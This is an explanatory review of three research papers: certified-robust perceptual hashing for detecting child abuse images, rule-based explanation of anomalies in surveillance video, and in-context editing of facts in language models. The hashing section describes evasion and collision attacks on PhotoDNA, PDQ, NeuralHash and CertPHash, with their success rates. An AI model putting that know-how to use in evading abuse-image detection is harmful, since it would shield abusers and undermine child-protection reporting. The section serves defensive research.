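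US companies have to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and image hashes such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ help them find it, as Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. PhotoDNA describes an image with 144 numbers, and PDQ uses 256 bits. Apple proposed its own 96-bit hash, NeuralHash, for checking pictures on users' devices.

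Matching can go wrong in two ways. In an evasion, a known illegal image no longer matches and gets through. In a collision, an innocent image matches a known one, and its owner may come under suspicion. An attacker could also cause collisions to get innocent pictures blocked or to overload the system. Cao co-wrote a 2023 study, *Squint Hard Enough*, that produced both errors in PhotoDNA and PDQ. More recently, *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* reported high rates of both in NeuralHash and PhotoDNA.

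### What CertPHash proves

In *CertPHash*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented what they describe as the first perceptual hash with certified robustness. Certified robustness is a proof that a model's output stays within stated bounds for every input change up to a stated size. Yang wrote the paper with Qichang Liu and Yinzhi Cao of Johns Hopkins, Christopher Brix of RWTH Aachen University and Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Liu worked on it as a summer intern.

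For an image x, a matching threshold Δ and a limit ε on the size of the change, the guarantee against evasion is:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₁ ≤ Δ  for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the hash of the image and δ is the change an attacker makes. The first measure, ‖·‖₁, is the sum of the differences between corresponding numbers in the two hashes. The second, ‖·‖∞, is the largest change to any single colour value in the image. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so with ε = 8/255 an attacker can independently raise or lower each value by up to 8 levels.

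There are too many combinations to try one by one, so CertPHash calculates the range within which each number in the hash must stay. Suppose an image has two pixels, p = 100 and q = 50, and a hash of three numbers.

| Number in the hash | Original value | Range if p and q can each change by 8 | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| p + q | 150 | 134 to 166 | 16 |
| p − q | 50 | 34 to 66 | 16 |
| p ÷ 2 | 50 | 46 to 54 | 4 |

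The largest changes add up to 36. If the matching threshold is 40, no permitted change can stop the image from matching, so the image is certified.

With a threshold of 30, the calculation would fail to certify the image, even though the image is safe. The first two numbers cannot both change by 16, because q would have to move up and down at the same time. The true maximum is 20. A certificate can therefore fail because the calculated ranges are too wide, even when no attack exists.

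In a real network, the calculation passes these ranges through one layer after another, so the excess width can build up. CertPHash also uses CROWN, a method that tracks how each layer's values depend on the original pixels. CROWN takes more computation but usually gives narrower ranges.

### Training the hash

CertPHash is a neural network trained to imitate an existing hash such as PhotoDNA. Some of its training images are unaltered, and others are randomly rotated, cropped, recoloured or compressed. The network learns to give each altered image the same hash as the original.

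Ordinary training would stop there. CertPHash also makes the calculated ranges part of the loss, the score that training tries to reduce:

L = L_evasion + λ · L_collision + μ · L_functionality

The evasion term is an upper limit on the distance between the network's hash of a changed image and the target hash. Reducing it pulls the whole range of possible hashes towards the target, including hashes that no known attack produces.

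On its own, the evasion term could push the network towards giving many pictures similar hashes. If every picture got the same hash, evasion would be impossible, but the system would be useless. To counter this, the collision term takes two different images and calculates d, a lower limit on the distance between their hashes after the worst permitted change. The penalty is max(0, Δ − d), where Δ is the threshold. If Δ = 40, a pair with d = 25 adds a penalty of 15, and a pair with d = 60 adds none.

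The functionality term, weighted by μ, keeps the ranges narrow early in training. This weight falls to zero while the permitted change grows from zero to its full size. The other weight, λ, sets how much collisions count relative to evasions.

### Certified rates and ordinary accuracy

Yang and colleagues used COCO, a collection of everyday photos, and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They trained on 60,000 images from each and checked another 10,000. The table shows the share of COCO images that they could certify against evasion, using networks that imitate PhotoDNA. The adversarially trained network learned from changes found by simulated attacks, without calculated ranges.

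| Training method | Up to 1 level | Up to 2 levels | Up to 4 levels | Up to 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.40% | 57.28% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, for 8 levels | 99.96% | 97.44% | 40.66% | 0.01% |
| CertPHash, for 1 level | 100% | 100% | 93.93% | 79.51% |
| CertPHash, for 8 levels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On MNIST, CertPHash certified 99.9% of images at 8 levels when imitating PDQ. The comparison excludes PhotoDNA and PDQ themselves because the proof method works only on neural networks.

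The adversarially trained network's 0.01% is partly due to wide ranges, but the network was also much easier to evade than CertPHash in real attacks. When the researchers attacked the COCO networks with changes slightly beyond the certified limit, they evaded the adversarially trained network 68.8% of the time and CertPHash 1.0% of the time.

The evidence on collisions is weaker. To rule them out, the researchers worked backwards from each hash to a region containing every image that could match it, then checked whether the regions of different images overlapped. This took too much computation for the larger network, so they did it only on MNIST. They certified 95.4% of MNIST images at PDQ's usual threshold of 90, considering only the test images and changes of up to 96 levels. On COCO, collision attacks succeeded slightly less often against CertPHash (18.7%) than against the adversarially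 trained network (21.7%).

To test ordinary accuracy, the researchers used 16 kinds of alteration that people make to images without trying to fool a matching system. They measured AUC, the chance that a system rates an image and its altered copy as more similar than two unrelated images. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Hash | Average AUC on COCO |
|---|---|
| CertPHash | 0.98 |
| PhotoDNA | 0.93 |
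| PDQ | 0.92 |
| NeuralHash | 0.84 |

This version of CertPHash was trained for changes of 1 level and is not the version with the perfect certified scores. Training for larger changes had little effect on how often CertPHash recognised altered copies, but it slightly increased false matches.

The researchers also tried a task closer to real moderation, using legal explicit images in place of illegal ones and celebrity portraits as the safe images. CertPHash averaged about 0.91, compared with 0.80 for NeuralHash, and did worst on mirrored images, at 0.72 to 0.76.

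The proof does not cover many changes, including mirroring, rotation, cropping, resizing, blurring, strong compression and any colour change above the limit. Even a slight rotation can move a dark edge onto a light background and change some pixels by far more than 8 levels. In tests, CertPHash often recognises such copies because it was trained on similar ones, but the proof does not guarantee that it will. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no fixed list of alterations can represent everything that happens to images online.

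Training on COCO took about six hours on one graphics processor, five times as long as ordinary training. Computing a hash afterwards takes no longer than with an ordinary network of the same design.

### Later tests of CertPHash

Other researchers have since found that CertPHash may produce far too many false matches. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 pairs of unrelated photos. The CertPHash network based on PhotoDNA matched 5.9% of the pairs, and the one based on PDQ matched all of them. None of the six other hashes tested matched more than 0.15%. Even a 5.9% rate would be unworkable for a large service, which compares each upload with a long list of known images.

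Sun and colleagues used only 100 photos and applied one threshold to all eight hashes, allowing up to 20% of the bits to differ. The usual PDQ threshold allows more, 90 of 256 bits, so using it probably wouldn't have prevented the PDQ version's failure. A mismatch in the training data might explain part of that failure, since the original paper's certified results for PDQ are for handwritten digits. That explanation doesn't apply to the PhotoDNA version, which the original researchers certified on photos.

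In *RD-PHash*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues found a likely reason for the false matches. They measured how evenly each bit of the hash splits a set of images, on a scale where 1 means that half the images get a 0 and half get a 1. PDQ scored 1.00, while two PDQ-based versions of CertPHash scored 0.50 and 0.43. A bit that has the same value for 89% of images would score 0.50, and it does little to tell images apart. They also found that CertPHash was barely harder to attack than PDQ when the attacker could not see inside the system.

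Three researchers worked on both studies, which promote rival defences, so a test by an independent group would be valuable. Still, the results suggest that CertPHash gained some of its resistance to evasion by making hashes too similar, which the collision term was meant to prevent.

Sun and colleagues also attacked CertPHash with changes larger than its certificate covers. An attacker with full knowledge of the system evaded it about 94% of the time, though even the smallest of these attacks changed colour values by about 11 levels on average. An attacker who could only submit images and see the resulting scores never succeeded.

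Their own defence, DualShield, adds random noise to both images, repeats the comparison many times and takes the majority result. It also makes small changes to an image before publication so that later copies are easier to recognise. With both measures, no attack in their tests evaded either version of CertPHash, but one version matches everything, so its result means little. Changing images before publication suits artists and photo agencies better than services looking for abuse images, which don't control the originals.

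### Follow the Rules: explaining unusual events in video

*Follow the Rules* (2024) presents AnomalyRuler, a system that flags unusual events in surveillance video and explains why it flagged them. Yang wrote the paper with Kwonjoon Lee, Behzad Dariush, Cao and Shao-Yuan Lo. According to a footnote, Yang did most of the work as an intern at the Honda Research Institute USA (HRI-USA).

Most earlier detectors learn from many hours of normal video and output only a score, so a guard can't tell why an alarm went off. A general language model can output an explanation but lacks information about what counts as unusual in a particular place. GPT-4V, for example, classified skateboarding as normal, although a campus may forbid it.

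AnomalyRuler learns what is normal in a particular setting from about ten frames of normal video. In the first stage, called induction, a vision-language model describes the people and surroundings in each frame. A language model, GPT-4 in the main tests, turns each description into rules for normal activity, then derives opposite rules for anomalies. If people in the frames are walking, "walking alone or with others" becomes a normal rule, and cycling, scooting and skateboarding become anomalies. The model then combines the ten sets of rules and keeps the normal rules that recur, so that one misread frame has less influence.

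In the second stage, deduction, the vision-language model describes every frame of the new video. AnomalyRuler searches the descriptions for words from the anomaly rules, such as "riding", and then smooths the results over neighbouring frames, so if one frame in a long cycling sequence lacks the word, AnomalyRuler adds it. Finally, a smaller language model, Mistral-7B, checks each frame against the rules and names the rule that applies.

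The researchers compared AnomalyRuler with 15 earlier methods on four benchmarks. AUC here is the chance that an unusual frame gets a higher score than a normal one.

| Benchmark | Scenes | AnomalyRuler | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ped2 | One pedestrian area | 97.9% | 99.2% |
| Avenue | One campus avenue | 89.7% | 93.7% |
| ShanghaiTech | 13 campus scenes | 85.2% | 85.9% |
| UBnormal | 29 computer-generated scenes | 71.9% | 71.8% |

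AnomalyRuler came first only on UBnormal, by 0.1 points, so the paper's claim of state-of-the-art performance is generous. Still, coming close to the earlier methods with ten frames and no training is a good result, because those methods all needed training on a full set of normal video, and many used extra information such as the positions of people's bodies.

On ShanghaiTech, Mistral-7B without the rules caught 6.2% of unusual frames, while AnomalyRuler, which uses them, caught 64.3%. It still missed more than a third, too many for a system working without human supervision.

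Many of the remaining errors came from the descriptions. In a test on 100 frames, AnomalyRuler gave both the right verdict and the right reason for 83. After the researchers corrected the descriptions by hand, it got 99 right. With BLIP-2, a weaker vision-language model, accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. BLIP-2 reported a skateboarder in a scene where people were only walking. LLaMA-2, a weaker replacement for Mistral-7B, often failed to follow the rules. Accuracy also dropped when the researchers used over 100 normal frames as examples.

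The rules can also be questionable. One published set lists "yellow objects (when not commonly seen)" and people bending down as anomalies. A few normal frames can't show everything that is harmless, so the language model's rules about the rest are guesswork. An operator can read the rules and delete the bad ones, which isn't possible when a detector outputs only a score.

Later work has pointed to the opposite problem, anomalies that the rules leave out. *Cerberus* (2025) looks for departures from normal behaviour instead of matching a list of expected anomalies, and it reports better detection than AnomalyRuler-base, a version without the final check by a language model. The full AnomalyRuler might have done better, since the final check had added 7.5 points on Avenue, though only 0.6 on ShanghaiTech. Cerberus also screens out routine frames with a small, fast model so that it can run in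 real time. By August 2026, *Beyond Hazard Resemblance* had listed AnomalyRuler among several detectors that use existing models without further training.

### RippleCOT: keeping related facts consistent

Changing one fact in a language model should often change its answers to other questions. If someone edits a model to name Richard Dawkins as the author of *Misery*, the model should also answer that the author of *Misery* is British. Researchers call this the ripple effect. Many editing methods fail to produce it because they change the model's answer to one question but not its answers to questions that depend on that fact.

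*RippleCOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. It adds five worked examples before the user's question, each with a new fact, a question, the reasoning and the answer. In the *Misery* case, the reasoning first identifies the author and then gives that person's nationality. The examples show the model how to break a question into steps and when to use the new fact. RippleCOT chooses examples whose questions resemble the user's, which raised accuracy by about 5% compared with a random choice.

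On MQuAKE-CF, a set of questions that take two to four steps, RippleCOT scored 81.7% with the model GPT-J, compared with 67.2% for the best earlier method. With Vicuna-7B, it scored 87.3%, compared with 33.8%. Zhao and colleagues report gains of 7.8% to 87.1%, but the upper figure comes from comparing RippleCOT with the weakest method, which scored 0.2%. Against the best earlier method in each test, its results ranged from 53.5 points higher to 2.7 points lower, the latter with GPT-J on another benchmark, RippleEdit.

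More capable models benefited less from RippleCOT. It beat a simple instruction to think step by step by 67 points on Vicuna-7B, but by 8.8 points on GPT-4o (87.9% against 79.1%). Current models reason much better than the models tested, so worked examples probably add less now.

The benchmark also contains edits that contradict each other. *DeepEdit* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that 998 of the 3,000 answers in a widely used part of MQuAKE therefore become wrong when a model receives all the edits at once. RippleCOT scored 79.9% on GPT-J with 3,000 edits. If RippleCOT used the same questions, a method that followed every edit perfectly would have scored only about 67%, so the 79.9% is hard to interpret. The tests with one edit at a time avoid this problem.

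*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) continues the work on the ripple effect by editing the linked facts together while preserving unrelated ones. On 200 MQuAKE questions, the method's average score was 9.4% higher than that of GLAME, the strongest competing method tested, and its lead was largest on four-step questions.
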